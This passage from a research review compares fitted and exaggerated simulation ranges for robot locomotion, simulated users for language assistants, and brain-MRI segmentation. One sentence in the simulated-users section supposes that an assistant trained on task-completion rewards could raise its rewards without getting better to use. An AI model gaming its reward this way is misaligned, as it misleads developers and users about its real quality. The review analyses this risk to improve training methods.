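More recent work on walking robots often fits one accurate simulator instead of a distribution of simulators. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang a robot in the air and swing all its joints for 20 to 60 seconds, slowly at first and then faster. Their method, PACE, then searches for the simulator settings that best reproduce the recorded joint positions. It fits each joint's inertia, damping, friction and position offset, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 settings for a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

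For one hip joint of a robot called Tytan, the fitted inertia was about four times the value expected from the single motor, so measuring the motor on its own would not have been enough. When Bjelonic and colleagues made the joint controllers stiffer, the fit still matched the robot's movements in the air, so it was not specific to the original controller settings.

During training, PACE keeps the fitted motor settings fixed but varies the ground friction, the terrain and random pushes within ranges that don't come from the in-air recordings. It therefore fits the robot but not its surroundings. ANYmal, a commercial four-legged robot, used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance with PACE than with an earlier method. Some of that saving may come from a new reward for saving energy rather than from the better simulator.

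*Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) isolates the effect of fitting the motors more directly, in a smaller experiment. It compared a policy trained with fitted motor settings and one trained with the defaults, in ten seven-second runs each on the real robot. The robot travelled 1.64 metres with the fitted policy and less with the default one, because it turned so much.

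Recordings can only help estimate the simulator settings that affect them. For example, nobody can estimate a box's friction from a recording in which it never moves. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses movements that provide more information about the settings. Without this step, the fitted simulator improved most tasks on real robots but did poorly when the robot had to control the tilt of its body, probably because the recordings contained too little tilting. The full method beat all the alternatives on that task too.

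Some differences between a simulator and a robot don't correspond to any setting. Gao and colleagues deal with these by training a correction, Δ, that changes each action before the simulator applies it:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

For example, if the real robot's motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ learns to weaken the leg movements in the simulator. The researchers then continue training the policy in the corrected simulator and run it on the real robot without the correction. In the replay experiment between two simulators, this kind of correction cut the error after one second from 80.8 to 37.9 mm, but did not reduce it over the first quarter of a second.

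Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the ankles, using 100 recordings. On the real humanoid, the average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that had not been used to fit the correction. The second result shows that the correction can help with a new movement, but it does not show whether the correction would help with a different robot or floor.

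### New robots, floors and loads

These methods estimate the settings of one robot, or one model of robot, with particular objects. More recordings narrow the fitted distribution, which helps if the same robot stays on the same floor, but not if the floor changes.

Suppose a fit puts a floor's friction at 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.01, while friction varies between real floors with a standard deviation of 0.15. A moderately slippery floor with a friction of 0.25 is one standard deviation below this floor if measured by the variation between real floors, but 15 if measured by the uncertainty of the fit. A policy trained on the fitted distribution would almost never encounter such a floor in training.

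DROPO could in principle estimate the variation between domains if its recordings came from several robots or objects. Tiboni and colleagues tried this in simulation with 50 short runs, each using a box with different properties. DROPO underestimated how much the boxes varied. It estimated the standard deviation of their mass as 0.108 kg, when the true value was 0.3 kg. It estimated the standard deviation of their sideways friction as 0.033, when the true value was 0.2, perhaps because the arm mostly pushed the boxes forwards. Policies trained on the fitted distribution still did nearly as well as those trained on the true one. The real-robot experiments used only one puck and one box.

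Other researchers have tested real robots under new conditions, although mostly without a fitted range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three training methods, including ordinary randomisation of the physical settings. All three produced policies that could walk on a laboratory's uneven and slippery floor, but the humanoid fell on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick with every policy trained by ordinary randomisation.

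*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an incline. A robot whose policy was trained without randomisation fell in nine of ten trials. Randomising friction and some properties of the robot gave mixed results, while randomising slopes produced a policy that could cross the incline, planks and grassy hills. Varying the wrong settings therefore helped only a little.

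Tests on new robots are rarer. *H-Zero* (2025) pretrained a policy for many humanoids, and it worked moderately well on several real robots it had not trained for. The robots were often jittery or unstable, and they drifted from the commanded speed. A little extra training for each robot reduced these problems, but that is adaptation to a known robot rather than generalisation to a new one. The same probably applies to *Beyond Domain Randomization*, in which a legged robot walked with a 15 kg load after its policy had been adapted using recorded data.

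Bjelonic and colleagues come closest to testing a fit on a new robot. They report that different ANYmal units can share one set of fitted values, although wear, firmware and changes to the simulator may leave small errors. This supports reusing a fit on another unit of the same model. They also applied their fitting procedure, PACE, to more than ten other robots, but each design needs its own fit, so this mainly shows that the procedure works on many designs.

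### Simulated users for language assistants

The equivalent of a physics simulator for a language assistant is a *simulated user*, usually another language model that plays a customer or student and replies to the assistant. Small differences from real people can accumulate here too. Suppose 5% of a real user's messages are ambiguous, compared with 1% of a simulated user's. A conversation with ten user messages would then include at least one ambiguous message about 40% of the time with the real user and about 10% of the time with the simulated one. An assistant trained with the simulated user would get much less practice at asking for clarification.

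Developers often simulate users by telling an ordinary assistant model to act as a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that this works poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. People often leave out details or phrase requests carelessly, then clarify them later. The researchers therefore trained models specifically to write the user's side of a conversation, and these behaved more like people.

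With these simulated users, GPT-4o's performance in conversations about coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues take this as confirmation that assistants struggle with more realistic users. But users who wrote nonsense would also lower the score, so the evidence that these users are realistic has to come from the separate comparisons with human behaviour. The experiment tested a finished assistant, so it does not show whether training with such users would improve it.

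*CollabLLM* (2025), which covers the part of the method that this experiment leaves out, trained an assistant with simulated users and then asked people to try it. In a writing task, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges for how well it understood them and how useful its responses were. Ratings from people are better evidence than a score from the simulator used for training. But the simulated users did not represent a measured range of differences between groups of people, so the trial does not test training on variation fitted to real shifts.

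Two studies from 2026 suggest that current simulated users would need considerable improvement before they could be used this way. Both use τ-bench, a test where an assistant handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and operating software tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 language models acting as customers with 451 real people. The simulated customers made the tasks easier, which inflated the assistants' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction when warranted.

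This is a particular problem for training, because feedback from a simulated user that praises every answer doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Developers could instead reward the assistant for completing the task according to fixed rules, but the same study found that such rewards were unrelated to the quality people perceived. An assistant could therefore learn to get higher rewards without becoming any better to use.

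In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. This is compatible with the finding that simulated users inflate success overall, because the average depends on the mix of tasks. Since the error changes direction with difficulty, developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

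The simulated users were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If each group of users counts as a domain, the simulator fits some domains better than others, and an assistant trained with it may improve least for the groups the simulator represents worst.

Switching the language model that simulated the user changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The differences between models come from how companies train them and needn't resemble the differences between people in Kenya and the United States, so training with several models as users may not give developers a realistic envelope.

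### Which steps have researchers completed?

None of these studies completes all four steps of the method. The table shows what each one did.

| Study | Real data used to fit the simulator | Trained a policy or assistant with it? | Test in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimOpt (Chebotar and colleagues) | One robot for each task | Yes | Same robot and objects |
| BayesSim (Ramos and colleagues) | None; the "real" data were simulated | Yes | None |
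| DROPO (Tiboni and colleagues) | One robot and object for each task | Yes | Same robot and object |
| PACE (Bjelonic and colleagues) | Recordings from each robot design | Yes | Same designs, including other ANYmal units |
| ASAP (Gao and colleagues) | One model of humanoid | Yes | Same model, including a new movement |
| User models (Naous and colleagues) | Human conversations | No; tested an existing assistant | Compared the user models with human behaviour |
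| *CollabLLM* | No fitted range of user groups | Yes | People used the assistant |
| Seshadri and colleagues | None; compared existing simulators with people | No | People in four countries |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | None; compared existing simulators with people | No | 451 people |

Most of the robot studies neither measure how settings vary across several robots or environments nor test the trained policy on one left out of the fit. Doing both looks fairly practical for robots of the same design. PACE needs only short recordings of a robot hanging in the air, so a laboratory with six robots could measure five, fit a distribution to the differences between them, and test the policy on the sixth, then repeat this with each robot left out in turn. Floors and loads would need their own measurements, because recordings made in the air contain no information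 about the ground.

For language assistants, researchers could measure how people in three countries phrase requests, correct mistakes and express dissatisfaction. They could then fit simulated users to those differences, train an assistant on those simulated users, and test it with people in a fourth country. If the four countries were exchangeable, the fourth would have a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the other three on any one measurement, so a convincing study would need more than four countries.

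## Is a fitted range better than an exaggerated one?

The answer depends mainly on how many domains the developers have measured and on whether the features they vary help to predict the label. Domain randomisation, which trains on variation well beyond the realistic range, works well for outlining structures in brain scans. Variation based on scanner physics did better in the one large comparison of the two, but the methods also differed in ways other than range.

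### The costs of a range that is too narrow or too wide

The main argument for exaggeration is that nobody knows what the next domain will be like. With five measured scanners, a sixth has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the observed range of a given setting. Suppose a classifier's error is 10% on scanners inside its training range and 30% on those outside. Its expected error on the sixth scanner is then 16.7%, so widening the range to cover every scanner would be worthwhile if the extra variation raised error by less than 6.7 points. With 39 measured scanners, the chance of falling outside is 5% and the expected error is 11%, so widening the range would be worthwhile only if it raised error by less than one point.

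A model used outside its training range may also fail without warning. Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2023), in *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*, trained networks to outline brain tissue in simulated scans with one timing setting varied between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds, then tested them on simulated scans of other people's brains at settings from 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. For the same brain, an ordinary network's estimates of white matter volume varied by 1.5% within the training range and 5.1% in the wider test, but its estimated uncertainty stayed fairly constant. The estimates of a network that also received the scan settings as an input varied by only 0.05% and 0.37%, and its uncertainty rose outside the training range.

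Excess variation can also do harm, for example by making the label wrong for the image. Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, describes a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Stretching the scan may change how old the brain looks, while the recorded age stays the same.

Training can also make a model ignore useful evidence. Suppose a network estimates the grade of a tumour, y, from two measurements. Colour gives y + b, where b is an offset that depends on the scanner, and shape gives y + e, where e is a random error with standard deviation σ. The offset and the error are independent and average zero. The network's estimate is w × colour + (1 − w) × shape. If the generator draws b with standard deviation t, the weight that minimises the average squared error in training is

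w = σ² / (σ² + t²)

On new scanners, where the real standard deviation of b is τ, the typical error is

√(w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²)

The table gives this error when τ is 1.

| Range used in training | Error if shape is precise (σ = 0.5) | Error if shape is vague (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the real range | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Real range | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Twice the real range | 0.47 | 1.12 |
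| Five times the real range | 0.50 | 1.73 |

When shape is a precise cue, a range five times too wide does less harm than one half as wide as it should be. But even doubling the range is worse than using no variation when shape is a vague cue, because the network stops using colour and has little to replace it with. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps explain why exaggeration might suit some tasks and not others.

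### Random contrasts painted onto anatomy

SynthSeg is a program that outlines structures in brain scans, and its training images are deliberately unrealistic. The generator starts from label maps, three-dimensional images in which each voxel holds the name of a structure instead of a brightness. Hoffmann describes the general procedure:

1. Pick a label map at random, then move, rotate, stretch and bend it.
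2. Draw a random brightness for each structure and paint the whole structure with it.
3. Corrupt the result with a smooth drift in brightness, blur, noise, a change of contrast and a loss of resolution.

The network has to recover the altered label map from the finished image. The generator makes a new image at every training step, so the left hippocampus may be brighter than the right in one image and darker in the next. If three tissues each get an independent random brightness, only one image in six has the order found in a standard T1-weighted scan, with white matter brightest and fluid darkest. The corruptions are also exaggerated. Hoffmann gives 10–20% as the usual drift in brightness across a real MRI scan, but recommends a range of 0–50% as a starting point for training.

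The generator creates each image from a label map, so the image always matches its label. This avoids much of the risk of exaggeration. It also means that errors in the original outlines do little harm and that a few maps are enough. Hoffmann reports reasonable performance with maps from five to ten people.

According to Hoffmann, realistic contrasts have worked worse than unconstrained ones even on the type of scan they imitate. This fits the left-hand column of the table above if a structure's shape and position are usually enough to identify it, although other explanations are possible.

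Hoffmann also compares 14 sets of published results from networks trained this way with those of other methods. For outlining structures in adult brains, SynthSeg ranked near the top against three to six alternatives, and its Dice score was on average 0.3 points below the best one on each dataset. Some networks that align two scans did worse, with average gaps of up to 2.3 points. Hoffmann co-wrote several of the methods compared. The alternatives were classical programs and networks trained with standard augmentation, so the comparison does not show how a fitted range would have done.

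The extra variety also uses up model capacity. One alignment network trained on random contrasts needed 256 filters in each of its ten layers, whereas an earlier one for a single type of scan used 16 to 32. Hoffmann reports training times from a week for outlining to a month or more for very large alignment networks. Bending the label maps improved alignment up to a point, but further bending gradually made it worse.

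Zalevskyi, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving cross-domain brain tissue segmentation in fetal MRI with synthetic data*, adapted SynthSeg to fetal scans. They used three sets of 40 scans, which differed in the hospital or in the software that combines blurry slices of a moving fetus into one sharp image. For each set, they trained one network on 35 real scans and another on 7,000 images generated from those scans' label maps, and tested both networks on the other two sets. The network trained on generated images had a significantly higher Dice score in all six tests.

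The networks trained on real scans had only ordinary augmentation, such as changes of contrast and added noise. The winner of a 2022 competition was a group of networks trained on 120 real scans with stronger random changes of brightness. It did slightly better than networks trained on generated images on the one set where Zalevskyi and colleagues compared them. But it was trained on over three times as many scans, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of variation is better.

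Their generator is also less arbitrary than the original. It merges the labels into four broad classes, such as white matter and grey matter, splits each class into up to four parts by brightness in the real scan, and gives each part a random brightness. The contrasts are exaggerated, but the pattern within each tissue comes from real fetal scans, where white matter is uneven because it is still maturing.

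### Scanner physics against random contrasts

Borges and colleagues replaced the random contrasts with an equation. They started from scans of 27 people that measure properties of the tissue itself. One of these is T1, which describes how quickly tissue recovers its magnetisation after a radio pulse. For MPRAGE, a common type of brain scan, the signal from each voxel is approximately

signal = G · PD · [1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) / (1 + e^(−TR/T1))]

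where G is the scanner's gain, PD is the density of hydrogen nuclei, TI is the delay between an initial pulse and the measurement, and TR is the time before the cycle repeats.

The scanner settings change the brightness of every tissue at once. With Borges and colleagues' average T1 values, a TR of 2,300 milliseconds and equal PD, white matter gives 2.7 times as much signal as grey matter when TI is 900 milliseconds, and 1.9 times as much when it is 1,100. A generator that draws each tissue's brightness independently will produce these combinations only occasionally.

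Borges and colleagues trained with TIs between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds and TRs between 1,100 and 2,800. The sites in ABIDE, one of their two real test collections, used TIs from 624 to 1,100 and TRs from 1,230 to 2,530. They don't say that they derived their ranges from these sites, but the result is much like a fitted range with a margin.

The comparison of manufacturers used 1,233 scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease: 682 from Siemens scanners, 303 from General Electric and 248 from Philips. The physics-based network had significantly higher Dice scores than SynthSeg for all three manufacturers, even though its tissue measurements and equation were both based on Siemens scanners. This network received the scan settings as an input, but a version without them still beat SynthSeg on the Siemens and General Electric scans.

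These scores probably measure agreement with another program rather than accuracy. In the ABIDE test, the reference was SPM, a widely used program that classifies tissue from brightness and an atlas of typical anatomy. Borges and colleagues don't name the reference for the ADNI test, but it was presumably SPM again.

That reference may favour the physics-based networks. SynthSeg outlines 31 separate structures, which Borges and colleagues merged into three tissues, for example by counting the whole thalamus as grey matter. The physics-based networks learned from T1-based labels, which treat the thalamus as a mixture. SPM also relies partly on brightness, so it may divide such structures in a similar way. If the merging rule moved 4% of the reference's white matter into grey matter, SynthSeg could score at most 0.98 for white matter, even with perfect outlines. Any advantage doesn't always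 decide the result, however, because SynthSeg agreed most closely with SPM on grey matter in the ABIDE test.

The methods also differed in other ways. SynthSeg has to handle any kind of scan, while the physics-based networks only had to handle the kind used in the test. Training for the physics-based networks also penalised differences between the features a network computed for the same brain under different settings, much as SimCons did for tissue slides. The comparison is therefore decent evidence for using a specialised generator when the type of scan is known, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the range.

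A third method in the same test, PSACNN, shows that a close fit is not enough. It estimates scan settings from the images it will be used on and generates training images to match. Borges and colleagues fitted their version to the ADNI scans themselves, which would normally be an unfair advantage, yet it had the lowest Dice scores for all three manufacturers.

Consistency across sites can also come with a loss of useful signal. Among the older people in ABIDE, SynthSeg's estimates of how grey matter changes with age agreed more closely between sites than the physics-based network's. But SynthSeg estimated a decline of about 0.09 percentage points of brain volume a year, half the physics-based network's 0.18, and Borges and colleagues consider SynthSeg's figure too small to match earlier research. Random contrasts may not be the cause, because PSACNN's estimate was just as low.

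### Augmentation that targets no particular shift

Some methods don't imitate scanners at all, whether realistically or not. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, tested two of them on MRI scans of the heart and prostate. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

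where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, the result looks like one scan with a faint second scan on top, and a voxel that is heart muscle only in the first scan gets the label "70% heart muscle". The other method, Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation, adds a wave pattern of random frequency and strength to the image and leaves the label alone.

Vaish and colleagues added these to the eight standard augmentations in nnU-Net, a popular program for outlining anatomy. They tested the networks on scans with 14 kinds of artificial corruption and on real scans from other datasets. The table gives Dice scores.

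| Added to standard augmentation | Heart, artificial corruptions | Heart, other dataset | Prostate, artificial corruptions | Prostate, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| MixUp | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.758 | 0.737 |
| Fourier | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Both | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.732 |

Both methods helped on the real datasets without measuring any scanners. For the heart, MixUp nearly matched a network that other researchers had trained on the second dataset (0.882). For the prostate, most of the gap between MixUp and the equivalent network (0.826) remained. Vaish and colleagues note that the anatomy also differs a lot between the prostate scans, which changing the images' appearance would not address.

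The Fourier method did better than MixUp on the artificial tests for both organs, but MixUp did better on the real datasets. One likely reason is that the artificial tests resembled the Fourier method's training images. The tests included spike noise, a scanner fault that puts a wave pattern across the image much as the Fourier method does.

Vaish and colleagues did not compare either method with a fitted range. Both methods take little compute and are easy to add, so tests of a fitted generator should compare it with them as well as with hand-set changes of colour and contrast.

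### Does variety matter more than realism?

According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies indicate that adding variation often improves transfer from synthetic to real images more than adding realism does. They cite a 2025 comparison of generative AI with simpler methods for detecting industrial objects, and *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018), an early and influential test of domain randomisation.

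Tremblay and colleagues wanted to detect cars in KITTI, a collection of real street photographs. They placed 3D models of cars at random positions and angles, covered them with random textures, and lit them with up to 12 random lights. They added floating cones, pyramids and other distracting shapes, and used a random photograph as the background. They compared these images with Virtual KITTI, a more realistic set made to copy KITTI's scenes. The table gives average precision on 500 real KITTI photographs for three detectors.

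| Detector | Trained on random scenes | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Advantage of random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | 6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

Training on the random scenes gave better results with two detectors, but the realistic scenes gave slightly better results with the best detector. The ranking also depended on the network that training started from. When Faster R-CNN started from a network already trained to detect objects in ordinary photographs, the random scenes gave 83.7 and Virtual KITTI 79.7.

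This is weaker support for variety than it looks. There were 100,000 random images and only 2,500 realistic ones, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Tremblay and colleagues also stopped training when performance on the test photographs levelled off and reported only the best results, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Virtual KITTI imitates one set of scenes, so it is more realistic but less varied than the random images, and the experiment had no realistic set that was equally varied.

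Removing one kind of variation at a time shows which kinds mattered. A slightly different version of Faster R-CNN, trained with all the variation, had an average precision of 73.7. This fell to 67.6 with fixed lighting and to 69.0 without random textures, but removing the floating shapes lowered it by only about one point.

Realistic scene layout seems to help. The detectors trained on random scenes were less precise when they had to find nearly all the cars, and Tremblay and colleagues suspect this was because their generator ignored context, such as rows of parked cars. *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018) added context to the random variation and reports better car detection on KITTI than with other synthetic data. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) likewise finds that industrial detectors benefit from both physics-based object placement and random materials and lighting.

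In their conclusion, Hofmeijer and colleagues write more cautiously that neither realism nor variation alone will close the gap. They also describe PASTA, a method that adds random variation to the fine detail of synthetic images, which otherwise varies too little. This significantly improves detection in real photographs. PASTA is not especially realistic, but its developers measured where variation was missing before they added any.

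### Direction and width

An envelope has both a width and a direction (which settings vary and how they vary together). The terms "realistic" and "exaggerated" often conflate the two. In the earlier example, the intensities of two stains have a correlation of 0.9. Doubling the width of the fitted joint distribution gives twice the real spread in every direction. If a developer instead doubles each stain's range and draws the two independently, the spread is 6.3 times the real one for combinations of one strong and one weak stain, but only 1.45 times for combinations in which both are strong or both are weak. Most of the exaggeration then produces slides that no laboratory would.

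Widening the range also can't make up for a missing kind of variation. Simulating heavier snowfall would not teach a lidar detector about snow that settles on cars. Similarly, Hoffmann warns that networks trained on random contrasts may still fail on faint ripples near sharp edges, or on breathing motion, if the generator leaves these out.

When developers know the physics well, the direction of variation is probably worth fitting, and its width can then exceed the measured range. Hoffmann recommends a range that covers and exceeds the effects expected in real data. The margin beyond the measured range should be larger when few domains have been measured, for example by using a prediction interval instead of the observed range. When the physics is poorly known, random contrasts or MixUp are a reasonable hedge, as long as the labels stay correct.

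A wide range is safest when the varied feature contributes little to the prediction. Brightness is a good candidate when the task is to outline a structure with a distinctive shape, but not when it is to find a lesion that differs from healthy tissue mainly in brightness. A small network also tolerates less exaggeration, because it must use part of its capacity on images that will never occur in practice.

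Developers can let training help set the width of the range. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019, it used automatic domain randomisation, which starts with almost no variation and widens a setting's range once the policy performs well at the edge of that range. The width then depends on what the policy can learn rather than on how much real conditions vary. Hoffmann describes a newer method that learns the ranges from real labelled images while training the network, which brings exaggerated variation closer to a fitted range.

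A simple experiment could separate the effect of direction from that of width. Developers would train four models with the same generator, drawing its settings either jointly or independently, at either one or three times the measured spread. If joint draws did better at both widths, the direction would be worth measuring even for developers who intend to exaggerate the range.
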